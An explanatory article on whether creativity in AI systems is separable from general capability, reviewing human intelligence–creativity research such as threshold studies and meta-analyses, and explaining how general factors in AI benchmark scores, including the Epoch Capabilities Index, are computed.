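# Is creativity separable from general capability in AI systems?

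## What it means for creativity to be separable from general capability

Psychologists define creativity as producing things that are both new and appropriate to the task. In AI research, general capability is the common factor behind systems' scores on many different tests, where a system that does well on one usually does well on the others. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether creativity in people is part of general intelligence or separate from it. The argument now extends to AI systems, where the question is whether the abilities to produce new ideas and new strategies rise with general capability or can be stronger or weaker than that capability would predict.

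AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, sits near one extreme. It could do nothing else, yet in a 2016 match it played a move, now famous as move 37, that *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) lists among examples of creativity. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can look like the opposite case. They pass exams written for experts in many fields, but may give nearly the same answer each time someone asks for a fresh idea. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. (People might do no better. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and the experiment had no human comparison group.)

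The two cases involve different meanings of "creative", so they are not exact opposites. AlphaGo is known as creative for the quality of a single move, while the complaint about the river is that hundreds of answers hardly vary.

### New, appropriate, and varied

Psychologists accept the two-part definition of creativity so widely that they call it the standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). The requirement of appropriateness excludes things like a random string of letters, which may be new but is worthless. Some philosophers object that a cleverly designed murder can be creative despite having no value. Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. By that standard, a new method of breaking into a bank's computers counts as creative if it works, even if using it is wrong.

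The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first, because Newton did not copy it. It is harder to tell whether a language model has copied an idea, because an answer that looks new may be in its training data, which includes a large part of the written web.

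Two kinds of thinking go into creative work. Divergent thinking is producing many different answers to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. Convergent thinking is finding the one answer that meets all the conditions, such as the word that goes with "cottage", "swiss" and "cake" (cheese). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist J. P. Guilford made divergent thinking central to the study of creativity in the 1950s and 1960s, and tests of it have since become the dominant way to assess creative potential. A score on such a test is different from creative achievement, meaning recognised creative work, and may or may not predict it well.

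For language models, we also need to distinguish single-response originality, which is how original one answer is, from output variety, which is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same request repeatedly. This distinction rarely comes up with people, because they don't take the same test dozens of times with no memory of earlier attempts. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) asked dozens of models for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, but "quasar" appeared in 39 of its 40 lists. Any one of those lists looks inventive on its own, but not to a reader who has seen all forty.

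### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also divides creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump or Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.

Exploratory creativity works within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules, most of them unstated. Dickens was exploring the space of English grammar when he used a long string of adjectives to describe Scrooge. Move 37 was also exploratory, because the rules of Go had always allowed it. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms until August Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, and Lobachevsky reached a new geometry by dropping one of Euclid's axioms. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* compares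 exploration to taking a small road that was already on the map, and the deepest transformations to re-routing the motorway.

Boden admits that the border between exploring and transforming is blurred. Even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was fundamental. This weakens confident claims about what machines can never do. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents built on language models can combine and explore but cannot transform, because each of their actions comes from a probabilistic model of human language. They would take an original non-Euclidean geometry or a new programming paradigm as a sign of transformation, but they think a systematic test for it may be impossible to design. Even if they are right, such agents could still do much creative work. Boden reckons that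 most historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploration, and that Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it.

The kinds also differ in how much general competence they seem to need. A program can explore a well-defined space with no knowledge of anything outside it, as AlphaGo did. Apt combinations draw on a broad store of knowledge, which is why Boden (2009) thought combinational creativity was the hardest kind for computers. It should therefore correlate more closely with general capability than exploratory creativity does. Boden considers creativity an aspect of intelligence in general, not a special faculty, but two abilities that rely on the same underlying processes can still vary separately.

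### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer adjusts the model so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of text. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

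Picking the next token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how often less likely tokens are picked. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to one. Suppose that after "Time is a" a model gives "river" a probability of 0.80, "thief" 0.15 and "weaver" 0.05. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 2 they become roughly 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, and at 0.5 "river" rises to 0.96. Near zero the program picks "river" every time. "River" remains the most likely word at any setting, and a high temperature makes nonsense more likely along with good answers that had low probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues collected their metaphors at a temperature of 1, so the river metaphor dominated mostly because of the models' own probabilities, not a low temperature.

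### Correlations and common factors

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. At 1, each extra point on one test goes with a fixed gain on the other. At 0 there is no straight-line relation, and below 0 high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, so even a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% unaccounted for. A correlation describes a group of models rather than any single model, and a different selection of models may give a different figure.

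When many tests all correlate positively, a statistician can compute a single score, called a common factor, that captures as much as possible of what they share. In people, the common factor behind mental tests is called general intelligence, or g. General capability is its counterpart in AI benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI systems. Researchers estimate it with an index of many benchmarks or with one broad exam such as MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions across academic subjects.

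Creativity tests can have a common factor of their own. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) scored 83 language models on 67 sets of creative tasks, grouped into six domains that ranged from humour to science. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation across the domains, so a model that wrote good jokes usually produced good research ideas too. The factor alone doesn't show whether this pattern comes from a single underlying ability, because it could also come from some developers spending more than others on everything.

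### Three senses of "separable"

Beaty and colleagues describe their creativity factor as "related to but separable from general knowledge and reasoning". "Separable" can mean three different things, and their evidence is relevant to all three.

In one sense, creativity is separable from general capability if the scores for the two are not perfectly correlated. The overall creativity score in *AGC-Bench* correlates at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro and at 0.55 with a set of abstract letter puzzles that test reasoning. Separability in this sense is a weak claim, because every test contains some measurement error, so even two versions of the same exam correlate at less than 1.

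Added prediction is a stricter standard, which a creativity score meets only if it improves the forecast of some creative outcome beyond what general capability already provides. Schapiro and colleagues measure this by predicting the outcome from MMLU-Pro, then correlating the creativity test with the part of the outcome that the prediction misses. They call the result the test's specificity. Beaty and colleagues offer similar evidence. After they controlled for reasoning and knowledge, their creativity score had a correlation of 0.34 with how well a model's ratings of creative work agreed with human ratings.

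Creativity is separable in the sense of independent change if a prompt, a setting or a round of training can alter it without altering general capability. Beaty and colleagues told 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective", and creativity scores rose by 1.40 on a standardised scale. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in ten other models raised scores by only 0.34. This contrast suggests independent change but doesn't establish it. The experiment checked that the answers were still valid, but not whether the models' general capability had stayed the same under the new prompt.

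One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose each of four models has an exam score that stands for general capability, a score on a creativity test, and a rating from editors for its short stories.

| Model | Exam | Creativity test | Story rating | Rating predicted from exam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 44 | 32 | 35 | −3 |
| B | 55 | 40 | 54 | 45 | +9 |
| C | 65 | 48 | 46 | 55 | −9 |
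| D | 75 | 68 | 68 | 65 | +3 |

The creativity test correlates with the exam at 0.83, so imperfect correlation holds. Added prediction fails, even though the creativity test also correlates with the story ratings at 0.71. The best straight-line prediction of a story rating from the exam is the exam score minus ten, and the creativity test's correlation with the differences in the last column is exactly zero, so anyone who knows the exam scores learns nothing more about the stories from the creativity test.

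Suppose that the instruction "avoid the first idea that comes to mind" adds ten points to every model's creativity score and story rating but leaves exam scores unchanged. Independent change then holds, but the correlations stay the same because the differences between models have not changed. Conversely, a creativity test might add a lot to what the exam predicts about story ratings, even if nobody knows how to raise creativity on its own.

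Separability matters to forecasters of dangerous capabilities because a general index is often the measure they have. If inventiveness follows general capability, a rising index gives warning of systems that could devise new attacks. If it does not, a system with a middling score may be inventive in a dangerous field, or a high scorer may have few new ideas. The current evidence is mixed. In the data that Schapiro and colleagues assembled, a ranking of creative writing by users' votes correlates with MMLU-Pro at 0.87, while one measure of output variety correlates with it at −0.59. If a creativity score improves on predictions made from the index alone, forecasters may have reason to track both. If creativity can change independently of general capability, any score may go out of date, since a new prompt or a little extra training could make a system more inventive after testing.

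## How intelligence and creativity are related in people

Most of the evidence on whether creativity is separable from intelligence in people comes from studies that give participants both an intelligence test and a divergent-thinking test, then correlate the scores. The correlation is nearly always positive, but well-known estimates range from 0.09 to 0.63. Much of that range comes from differences in measurement.

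Intelligence test scores, or IQs, are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 (the usual measure of spread), so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. In the most common divergent-thinking test, the Alternate Uses Task, people list uses for an everyday object such as a shoe or an umbrella, often within a couple of minutes. Researchers either count the ideas, which gives a fluency score, or have judges rate how original they are.

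### Why the reported correlation has grown

In 1965 Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan gave 151 children tests of creativity and intelligence. They ran the creativity tests as games without time limits, so that exam nerves would not affect both sets of scores and inflate the correlation between them. The average correlation between a creativity test and an intelligence test was 0.09, which psychologists took as strong evidence that the two abilities were distinct. Forty years later K. H. Kim averaged the results of the available studies and got a correlation of 0.17, which means that the two kinds of score shared only about 3% of their variation.

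Unreliable tests make figures like these too low. A test's reliability is the correlation we would expect between two equivalent versions of it, and luck, tiredness and the choice of questions all lower it. Random error in either test weakens the correlation between them. If researchers know both reliabilities, they can estimate what the correlation would be with perfect tests:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

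If the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.8 and the creativity test 0.6, Kim's correlation of 0.17 becomes 0.17 / √0.48, or about 0.25. The corrected figure estimates the correlation between the underlying abilities. Anyone making predictions from the test scores alone still has to use 0.17. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If a child is ill on the day of both tests, the illness lowers both scores and inflates the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further.

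In 2008 Paul Silvia reanalysed Wallach and Kogan's data using latent variables, which are common factors that a statistical model estimates from several tests. Random error isn't shared between tests, so the model leaves most of it out. The relation between intelligence and divergent thinking rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The simple formula for correcting test error gives nearly the same answer. In their data, creativity tests correlated with each other at 0.41 on average and intelligence tests at 0.51. If we use these averages as the reliabilities of single tests, 0.09 becomes about 0.20.

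The largest recent summary is by Gerwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, who combined 849 correlations from 112 studies and 34,610 people. Their estimate is 0.25, which looks like a clear increase on Kim's 0.17, but they corrected for unreliability and Kim did not. Without the correction, the studies from Kim's period average 0.19, and later studies show no significant difference from them. The relation between the two abilities hasn't strengthened since 2005. Researchers have become better at allowing for the weakness of their tests. (Many studies did not report reliabilities, so Gerwig and colleagues filled the gaps with averages of 0.78 and 0.79.)

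Studies that use latent variables and a broad set of tests find stronger correlations. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) lists recent estimates between 0.40 and 0.51. The highest well-known estimate, 0.63, comes from *Intelligence and Creativity Share a Common Cognitive and Neural Basis* (Frith, Elbich and colleagues, 2021), a study of 186 young adults. A correlation of 0.63 means that intelligence accounts for about 40% of the variation in the creativity factor.

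These higher figures differ from 0.17 in what they measure, not only in accuracy. A latent variable contains everything that its tests have in common, which may include things other than creativity, such as how quickly people write or how hard they try in a laboratory. It also leaves out whatever is specific to one task. If the ability to invent odd uses for a brick is partly distinct from the ability to imagine the consequences of being able to fly, the model treats the distinct part as noise.

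### How the test conditions matter

The correlations vary widely around the average of 0.25. Gerwig and colleagues estimate that 92% of the variation among their 849 correlations reflects real differences between studies and measures rather than chance. How researchers gave and scored the creativity tests explains some of these differences.

| Creativity test | Correlation with intelligence | Studies |
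|---|---|---|
| Given as a game | 0.07 | 10 |
| Given as a test | 0.27 | 100 |
| Scored for number of ideas | 0.20 | 76 |
| Scored for originality | 0.31 | 26 |
| Scored on a combination of measures | 0.37 | 27 |
| "Be creative" instruction, scored for originality | 0.34 | 12 |

Intelligence seems to matter more when people have to judge their ideas as well as produce them. Someone trying to be original has to notice that using a brick as a doorstop is an obvious idea, reject it and keep searching, while someone who only needs a long list can write down whatever comes to mind. When researchers told people to be creative but counted only the number of ideas, the correlation with intelligence fell to 0.17, so the instruction alone does not explain the higher correlation.

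Convergent thinking probably has a similar effect. The review *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* reports that creativity tests with a convergent part correlate more closely with intelligence than purely divergent tests do. The choice of tasks in a test battery can therefore make creativity look more or less separable from intelligence.

Wallach and Kogan would say that the figure for games is the more accurate one, because exam conditions reward speed and composure in both tests and so create a correlation that has little to do with creativity. But a child who treats the task as a game may not try very hard, and low effort would hide a real relation. Gerwig and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. The games also usually had no time limit, and this may explain the difference better than the setting does.

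The same research offers some evidence that creativity is separable from intelligence, in the sense that one can change without the other. Gerwig and colleagues cite experiments and meta-analyses in which people gave more original answers when the instructions asked for creativity instead of a large number of ideas. The instructions almost certainly didn't make anyone more intelligent. However, people may only have learned from them what the researchers wanted. In that case, the instructions changed how people used their ability, not how much of it they had.

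### Creative achievement

Researchers usually measure creative achievement by asking people what they have done. The Creative Achievement Questionnaire covers ten fields, including music, inventions, scientific discovery and cooking, and lists eight statements for each, from having no training to having won awards or published work. Most people score low in most fields, and a few score very high.

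Intelligence is more weakly linked to creative achievement than to divergent thinking. In *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021) combined 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an average of 0.16, or about 0.21 after a rough correction for measurement error. If both scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 would give someone in the top tenth for intelligence about a 16% chance of being in the top tenth for creative achievement, compared with 10% for people in general.

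The correlation differed by field, at 0.19 for science and engineering, 0.09 for the arts and 0.06 for everyday creativity such as cooking and humour. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that it is higher in science because science demands more reasoning and because people who do well at school are more likely to choose it. The second explanation would produce a correlation even if intelligence did little to help scientists in their work.

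The figure of 0.16 may be too low. Creative achievement also depends on motivation, training, money and other people's judgement, and many intelligent people do not want to write a novel. The average participant was also only 27, an age at which many future novelists and scientists have achieved little, though measuring achievement later does not obviously raise the correlation. Karwowski and colleagues describe a study that compared intelligence at ages 11 and 13 with creative achievement at 52. It found a correlation of 0.05 among 1,594 people who had taken one intelligence test and 0.09 among 255 who had taken another.

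If divergent-thinking scores and achievement were related only through intelligence, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with intelligence, which is 0.25 × 0.21, or about 0.05, using the corrected figures. A stronger correlation would make creativity separable in the sense of added prediction. Studies have found links between the tests and the achievement questionnaire. However, *Back to the Basics*, a paper on how creativity measures correspond to creative output, points out that listing uses for objects looks nothing like songwriting, web design or cooking. It also raises the possibility that the tests largely measure intelligence. A test score is thus weak evidence of whether someone will produce creative work.

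### Does the correlation disappear above an IQ of 120?

The figures so far rest on the assumption that intelligence matters equally at every level. But many psychologists have thought that above an IQ of about 120, more intelligence brings no more creativity. If they are right, a correlation measured in the whole population is weak evidence about the people most likely to make discoveries.

This threshold hypothesis grew out of a different claim by J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1967 that a high IQ was not sufficient for a high level of divergent thinking but was "almost a necessary condition". On a graph with intelligence along the bottom and creativity up the side, Guilford's claim predicts that people will fill a triangle, because those with low intelligence all have low creativity while those with high intelligence can have any amount. The threshold hypothesis predicts a line that rises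 until an IQ of 120 and then goes flat.

A triangular plot of creativity against intelligence does not imply a threshold above which average creativity stops rising. Suppose each person's intelligence sets a ceiling on their creativity, and people are spread evenly between zero and their ceiling. Average creativity is then half the ceiling, so it keeps rising with intelligence while the spread widens. According to Weiss and colleagues, Guilford and Christensen later tested the threshold themselves. In one group of tests, 20 of 25 graphs were roughly triangular, but none of the graphs in their research showed a break, and they rejected the threshold.

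The oldest test of the threshold hypothesis divides people at an IQ of 120 and compares the correlation between intelligence and creativity in the two groups. This method tends to show a threshold whether or not one exists, because a correlation falls when a study includes only a narrow range of cases, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose that intelligence and creativity correlate at 0.30 in the whole population and that the relation is a straight line throughout. An IQ of 120 is 1.33 standard deviations above average, and about 9% of people score higher. Their scores lie close together, with a standard deviation of about 6 points instead of 15. Let u be the ratio of those two figures, about 0.41. The correlation within the group is then

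r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²) = 0.123 / 0.962 ≈ 0.13

The same formula gives a correlation of 0.26 for everyone below 120, twice the 0.13 for those above it. Yet in this example, 15 extra IQ points go with the same gain in creativity, 0.30 of a standard deviation, in both groups. The correlation is lower in the able group because its members differ less in intelligence, while everything else that affects creativity varies just as much. The lower correlation therefore doesn't mean that intelligence matters half as much for the very able. A comparison limited to the strongest AI models could mislead in the same way.

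Small samples can also hide a real correlation. If a study has 47 people above the threshold and the true correlation among them is 0.13, the result will be statistically significant only about one time in seven. The other six times, a researcher could wrongly report that the correlation had vanished. Kim's average correlation was only slightly lower for samples above an IQ of 120 (0.201) than for samples below it (0.235), and the difference was not significant.

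### The search for a breakpoint

A better method, segmented regression, fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and tests whether their slopes differ. Selecting people by intelligence does not change the slope of a straight line, so range restriction alone cannot create a false breakpoint. Researchers also don't need to choose a breakpoint of 120 in advance, because the method searches for the point where the slope changes most.

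In 2013, Emanuel Jauk and colleagues looked for breakpoints in the relationship between intelligence and creativity in 297 adults. The slope changed at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas, about 100 for originality by a lenient standard, and about 120 for originality by a strict one. They found no breakpoint for creative achievement, the outcome that matters most outside the laboratory, which continued to rise with intelligence among the very able. Jauk and colleagues took their results as support for the threshold hypothesis, since more demanding kinds of creativity seemed to need more intelligence. But the different breakpoints, and the lack of one for achievement, could equally suggest that there is no single threshold.

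Weiss and colleagues looked for breakpoints in two other samples, one of 456 Austrians aged 13 to 20 and one of 438 adults. They used three methods: segmented regression, a test of whether the spread of creativity scores changed with intelligence, and a method that re-estimates how the creativity tests relate to one another at successive levels of intelligence. None showed a threshold in either sample. The spread of creativity scores did not grow with intelligence, which also counts against Guilford's triangle.

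Only 47 people in the first sample and 43 in the second scored above the usual threshold, so Weiss and colleagues could have missed a modest change there. They partly address this by citing two studies, of 1,328 and 1,070 students, that deliberately included many gifted participants and found no threshold. Dechaume, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *Is intelligence necessary and sufficient for creativity?*, analysed 854 children, including 238 with an IQ above 130, and found no significant breakpoint in the relationship between total IQ and any of their creativity measures.

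The studies that do report breakpoints find them in different places. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2017) put them at about 109 for the number of ideas and 117 for originality, in 568 Chinese children. *Unravelling the tapestry* (Repeykova, Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy, 2025) found breakpoints at 128 for Russian students and 100 for students in the United Arab Emirates, but it tested only 53 people in each country. Only nine of the Russian students scored above their breakpoint, and only four of the Emirati group scored below theirs. Repeykova and colleagues advise caution about the result.

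*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 on an enrichment programme in Hong Kong. The overall correlation between intelligence and creative potential was only 0.12. The relationship did not change significantly at an IQ of 120, but it did near 102. Below that point, ten extra IQ points were associated with about one more idea on the Alternate Uses Task, compared with about 0.3 of an idea above it. The breakpoint stayed close to 102 when the data were resampled, and smooth curves flattened at roughly the same IQ.

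This supports the idea of diminishing returns, but only weakly. The bent line scored about two points better than the straight one on the measure Chiang and colleagues used to choose between models, which rewards fit and penalises complexity. They treat a gap of more than six to ten points as strong evidence. They also counted ideas without rating their originality, and fluency correlates less with intelligence than originality does. Finally, the relation only weakened above 102, whereas under the classic hypothesis it should disappear above 120.

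Intelligence and creativity scores could also correlate more strongly at lower IQs because illness or low motivation reduces some people's scores on both tests. Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, simulated people whose true intelligence and creativity were unrelated. They then multiplied both of each person's scores by a number between 0 and 1 that represented illness or low motivation. Most people's scores fell only slightly, but a few people's fell sharply on both tests. In one example with 400 simulated people, the two scores correlated at 0.32 below an IQ of 120 and −0.09 above it, and segmented regression found a significant breakpoint at 120.

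The average IQ in the Hong Kong sample was about 120, so a score of 102 was low for that group. Some of the students who scored below 102 may have been bored or unwell during both tests. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would fit a steep slope at the bottom and a shallow one above. It would also fit Jauk's results, because how people feel on the day has little effect on their answers to a questionnaire about past achievements.

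The case for a threshold at 120 is therefore weak. No agreed theory supports it, and the oldest test of it is biased in its favour. The creative gains from intelligence may still shrink at higher levels, at least in the number of ideas people produce.

### Is intelligence necessary for creativity?

Guilford's original claim could be true even if there is no threshold. Some researchers test it with necessary condition analysis, which focuses on the top left corner of the graph, where people with low intelligence and high creativity would be. The method draws a ceiling over the highest points and measures how much empty space lies above it. A large empty corner suggests that nobody reaches high creativity without some minimum of intelligence. *Is creativity without intelligence possible?* (Karwowski, Dul et al., 2016) applied the method to eight studies with 12,255 participants in total and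 found the expected empty corner in all eight.

But a corner can be nearly empty even when intelligence and creative achievement are unrelated, because few people have outstanding creative achievements and few have very low intelligence scores, so chance alone will produce few people with both. Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin (2017), in *Necessity as a Function of Skewness*, simulated unrelated variables with lopsided distributions to see how much empty space to expect. They then looked at a published analysis that compared the childhood intelligence of 1,594 people with their achievement at 52. It had found that 25% of the graph was empty. If intelligence scores were symmetrically distributed and unrelated to achievement, about 33% should have been empty, so the apparent necessity was no stronger than an unrelated variable would have produced.

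An ordinary correlation can also leave the low-intelligence, high-creativity corner of a scatterplot empty, even if intelligence is not necessary for creativity. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Questionable necessity effects on creativity in the workplace*, re-examined a study of 1,384 French workers which had concluded that traits such as confidence in one's own creativity were necessary for creative work. They generated data with the same correlations but no necessary conditions, and every effect in the original study was smaller than those in the generated data. The study did not measure intelligence, but the objection applies to any study that uses the same method.

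Dechaume and colleagues report that high scores for divergent thinking required a minimum processing speed, and that high scores for combining elements into a single finished idea required a minimum IQ or level of reasoning. These requirements are plausible, but the evidence for them is convincing only if the pattern is stronger than the correlations and lopsided scores would produce anyway. Guilford's claim fits common sense, since nobody can improve a proof they cannot follow, but the statistical evidence for it is much weaker than one would expect from the sample sizes.

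Intelligence may also matter more to creativity in some people than in others. Harris, Williamson and Carter (2019), in *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement*, argue that its effect depends on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about ideas and interest in art. In a sample of 1,276 adults in the United States, intelligence was more strongly related to creative achievement among people with high openness. Within that group, it helped to distinguish high achievers from extremely high ones. This is nearly the reverse of the old threshold hypothesis, because intelligence still matters at the highest levels of achievement for people inclined to use it.

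The idea would help explain why the average correlation with achievement is so low. A sample that mixes people who want to create with people who don't will show a weak link even if intelligence matters a great deal for the first group's achievement. Weiss and colleagues are wary of such refinements because each extra trait gives researchers another way to search their data until they find a pattern.

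### Part of intelligence, overlapping with it, or distinct

Several influential theories treat creativity as part of intelligence, placing divergent thinking below general intelligence alongside abilities such as memory and reasoning. The best evidence for this view comes from correlations between latent variables. Gerwig and colleagues put the usual correlation between reasoning ability and acquired knowledge at 0.60 to 0.70, and psychologists regard both as parts of intelligence. Frith and colleagues found that creativity correlates with intelligence at 0.63, which would make the case for including it about as strong. They also found that 46% of the brain connections in the networks that predicted intelligence or creative thinking were common to both. But 0.63 is unusually high, and the case is weaker at the more typical 0.40 to 0.51. Even if creativity is part of intelligence, the two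 could still be separable, since memory is also part of intelligence and people with equal IQs can have very different memories.

The view that creativity is distinct from intelligence has lost ground since 1965, mainly because the near-zero correlation Wallach and Kogan found was largely due to unreliable tests. Results from game-like testing still support the view, as do the more important results on creative achievement. Intelligence has a correlation of only 0.09 with achievement in the arts, so almost all of the variation in achievement must have other causes. But many of those causes, such as ambition, wealthy parents or a good teacher, are not creative abilities, so the weak correlation does not show that a separate ability called creativity explains the rest. Studying the genetics of achievement may help resolve this. *Creative Achievement* (Bates, 2026) takes this approach and reports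 evidence both for overlap with general cognitive ability and for independent traits.

Most of the evidence fits the view that intelligence and creativity overlap. A study described by Gerwig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between reasoning ability and originality. The ability to update working memory, which holds information while someone is using it, predicted reasoning and, to a lesser extent, originality. The ability to suppress distracting or habitual responses predicted only originality. These results suggest that some mental processes contribute to both reasoning and originality, while others contribute to only one.

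Overlap is also the easiest view to defend, because almost any correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with it. Comparing specific models of how the abilities fit together is a sharper test. In *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, Warne, Golightly and Black (2022) compared nine plausible models using an intelligence test and two versions of a well-known creativity test, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. They registered the models before analysing the data, and none fitted well. Psychologists are confident that people's scores on the two kinds of test are positively but imperfectly correlated, but they have not established whether the tests measure one ability or two.

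## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Scores on different tests correlate more strongly across language models than across people. A general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests, while published figures for language models run from about 50% to 90%. Any claim that creativity is separable from general capability depends on what this factor measures.

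### How to find a general factor

The data form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a table of 591 models and 12 tests. Three of the tests are enough to show the method. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. In WinoGrande, the model picks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence.

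The columns first have to be on the same scale. Standardising a score means subtracting the column's average and dividing by the column's standard deviation. Models averaged 18% on GSM8K and 72% on HellaSwag, with a standard deviation of about 21 points on each. A score of 60% is therefore two standard deviations above average on GSM8K but 0.6 standard deviations below average on HellaSwag.

The next step is to correlate every pair of columns. HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlate at 0.95, GSM8K and WinoGrande at 0.69, and HellaSwag and GSM8K at 0.58.

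Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance.) For these three tests, the weights are 0.59 for HellaSwag, 0.52 for GSM8K and 0.62 for WinoGrande. The resulting sum, called the first principal component, has a variance of 2.49. Each standardised column has a variance of 1, which makes 3 in total, so the first component accounts for 2.49 / 3, or 83%, of the variation. The analysis then finds a second component in the same way from the variation that is left.

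If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation, r, the first component's share among k benchmarks would be

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The average correlation among the three tests is 0.74, which again gives 83%. Comparing shares from different studies is risky because, under the formula, the share also depends on the number of benchmarks. An average correlation of 0.5 gives a first-component share of 63% with four benchmarks but only 51% with forty.

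Finally, researchers compare the result with random data, because chance correlations will make one component larger than the others. They shuffle each column separately, which breaks any link between the benchmarks, and repeat the analysis thousands of times. They treat a component as real only if it is larger than the equivalent component in, say, 95% of the shuffled tables.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

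Principal component analysis needs a complete table, but most tables of AI scores have many gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five cells are empty. Its method for handling the gaps became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. The method is based on item response theory, which is used in educational testing and can compare students who took different exams.

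The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the predicted score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the predicted score on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, rises from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%.

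A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that fit the scores. Models tested on two benchmarks link them. If those models did worse on one, it is probably harder, and a model tested only on the harder one gets credit for the difficulty. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The index began with about forty benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with scores for 264 models.

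The formula assumes there is one underlying ability, so it would give every model a single number even if the benchmarks had little in common. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. The formula predicts scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, though those same scores went into the estimates.

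The prediction errors differ by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Among more recent models, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on an index made only from software benchmarks. A difference of two or three points in the general index is therefore a poor guide to which model is better at a particular kind of work, though a difference as large as the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2 is a much better one.

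### How strong is the factor?

All 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study correlated positively with each other, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates to avoid counting the same evidence many times. Most of the models were small by today's standards, so the exact figure is now mainly of historical interest.

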